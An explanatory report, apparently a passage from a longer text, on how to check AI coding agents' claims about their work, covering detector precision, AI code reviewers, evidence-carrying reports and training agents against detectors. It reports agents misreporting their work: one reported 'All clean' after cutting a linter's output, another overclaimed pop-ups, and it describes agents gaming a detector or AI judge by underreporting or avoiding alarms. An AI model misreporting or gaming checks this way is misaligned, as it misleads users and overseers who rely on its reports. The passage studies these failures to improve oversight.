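| Detector | False-alarm rate | Precision in its own test | Precision if 5% are wrong | Precision if 2% are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FaithDetector | 2.2% | 91% | 67% | 44% |
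| Plain request to GPT-6 Astra | 4.2% | 79% | 43% | 23% |
| Nguyen and colleagues' comment detector | 5.9% | 94% | 45% | 24% |

The comment detector has the highest precision only because half of the comments in its test were inconsistent with the code. If both tools were tested on data with the same share of errors, it would raise more false alarms than FaithDetector for each real error found.

A check with 44% precision can still be useful. A reviewer would look at 394 claims instead of 10,000 and miss only 26 of the unsupported ones. But people who find that more than half of the alarms are false may start to ignore them all. The calculation also assumes that the remaining errors would be as easy to spot as today's, and they may well be harder.

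### When one model wrote both the text and the code

Even a check that catches every mismatch between code and documentation can't show whether the code does what people wanted. Suppose an agent misunderstands 10% of its tasks. It writes the code and the docstring from the same understanding, so they might match 95% of the time whether or not that understanding is right. A match would then leave the chance that the agent misunderstood the task at 10%.

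If a person wrote the description from the original request, and it matched misunderstood code only 20% of the time, a match would reduce the chance of a misunderstanding to about 2%. The match is better evidence because the person and the agent are unlikely to make the same mistake.

A work record is partly independent of the agent, because the agent chooses which tests to run but other software records whether they passed. But if the agent has misread the task, it may run the wrong tests, and the record will accurately show that they passed.

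A second AI reviewer has a similar problem if it isn't told what the code should do. Zietsman (2026) tested this in *The Specification as Quality Gate* with small Python functions, each containing one planted bug. AI models reviewed the functions without a specification, and he separately ran executable scenarios, which are examples that state a situation, an action and the required result. Claude found all five textbook bugs, such as a loop that stops one step too early, in every review.

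The models did worse on bugs that broke the rules of a particular field. One function accepted medical codes that the official coding guidelines forbid as a main diagnosis. Four models reviewed it five times each, and none of the 20 reviews found the bug. Another function swapped the fuel reserves required for jet and piston aircraft. Claude defended the swapped values as correct in all five reviews, while Gemini caught the error every time.

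The scenarios caught all 15 bugs across the three experiments, but this shows little because whoever wrote them knew where the bugs were. The second experiment is more informative because of a mistake. It was meant to test Claude without a specification, but the original docstrings stated the correct rules. Claude could find the bugs by comparing the code with the docstrings, so Zietsman had to replace them. A docstring can therefore help a reviewer find a bug if it's accurate rather than based on the same misunderstanding as the code.

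### AI reviewers with a written request

Giving the reviewer the original request helps only as far as the request is complete. Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, had three Claude 5.5 models review 90 patches that agents had written for the web framework Django. The reviewers could read the problem description, examine the code and run their own tests. All the patches had passed a standard benchmark's tests, but 55 were wrong by a stricter standard based on the official fix.

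The researchers tried each model at three levels of effort. The largest model, Opus, produced the best result when run at high effort. It accepted 25 of the 55 wrong patches (45%) and rejected 2 of the 35 correct ones. The smallest model, Haiku, accepted 43 of the wrong patches (78%) at low effort. If one in six incoming patches were wrong, using Opus at high effort would raise the share of accepted patches that are correct from 83% to 91%.

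Some of these acceptances may have been reasonable. For 32 of the 55 wrong patches, the problem description may not have required the behaviour that the stricter tests checked. It clearly required that behaviour for only six. Opus, one of the three models under test, made these judgments, and the researchers recommend that a person repeat them. If the judgments are right, many of the apparent failures came from incomplete problem descriptions, and even a more diligent reviewer could not have known what the developers wanted.

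Opus's memory of the official fix may also have interfered with its reviews. When it relied on such a memory, it accepted 71% of the wrong patches, compared with 46% in its other reviews, although differences in difficulty could explain this. Two of the three authors work for Trust My Bot, whose software uses AI reviews to decide whether to let changes through. They therefore have an interest in the subject, but these results do little to promote the product.

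### Reports that carry their evidence

Agents could also write reports that are easier to check. Yang and colleagues propose that agents cite the supporting record for each claim about completed or working software, and state the version, the conditions of the check and anything still unverified.

In one session, an agent ran a tool that checks code for errors and formatting problems. The agent reported "All clean" after cutting the tool's output to one line, which showed that the tool had checked 236 files and applied no fixes. A later check found a formatting error. If the agent had included that line in its report, the user could have seen that it showed only that the check had run.

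For the retry function, an agent might report:

> Added a retry with three tries and tested that it recovers from timeouts.

Under the proposal, the same work could produce this report:

> In commit 7c1e04b, `send_with_retry` tries at most three times. One test passed on that commit, against a server that responded immediately (test log, line 42). Recovery from a timeout has not been checked yet.

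The second report is longer, but ordinary software could check much of it. A script could confirm that the pull request contains this commit and that the log shows a passing test for it. A person or a model would still have to judge whether the test supports the claim, since an agent can cite a real test that is barely relevant to the claim.

The same format would help when one agent hands unfinished work to another. The researchers suggest that progress notes list confirmed results with their evidence, and keep a separate list of checks that nobody has done. The next agent would then be less likely to treat a plan as a finished result.

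### Training agents against a detector

Developers could also use a detector's output to train agents to write more accurate reports. But if they reward only the absence of false claims, an agent can score well by reporting very little. In one session, an agent reported adding an explanatory pop-up in seven places but had missed one of them. A useful correction would keep the six true claims and mention the missing pop-up. Deleting the whole statement would also remove the error, but the user would no longer learn about the six pop-ups the agent had added.

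To discourage this, Yang and colleagues suggest scoring three reports of the same work: one that overstates it, one that is accurate and one that is too cautious. All three should get the same credit for the work itself, but only the accurate one should get full credit for reporting.

Training against a detector may also teach agents to avoid its alarms without making their reports more accurate. Yang and colleagues cite a project in which a model's scores from an AI judge rose but its accuracy did not. Fewer alarms after such training would not by itself show that the reports had improved. To find out, people would have to compare a random sample of reports, including some that the detector had passed, with the work records.
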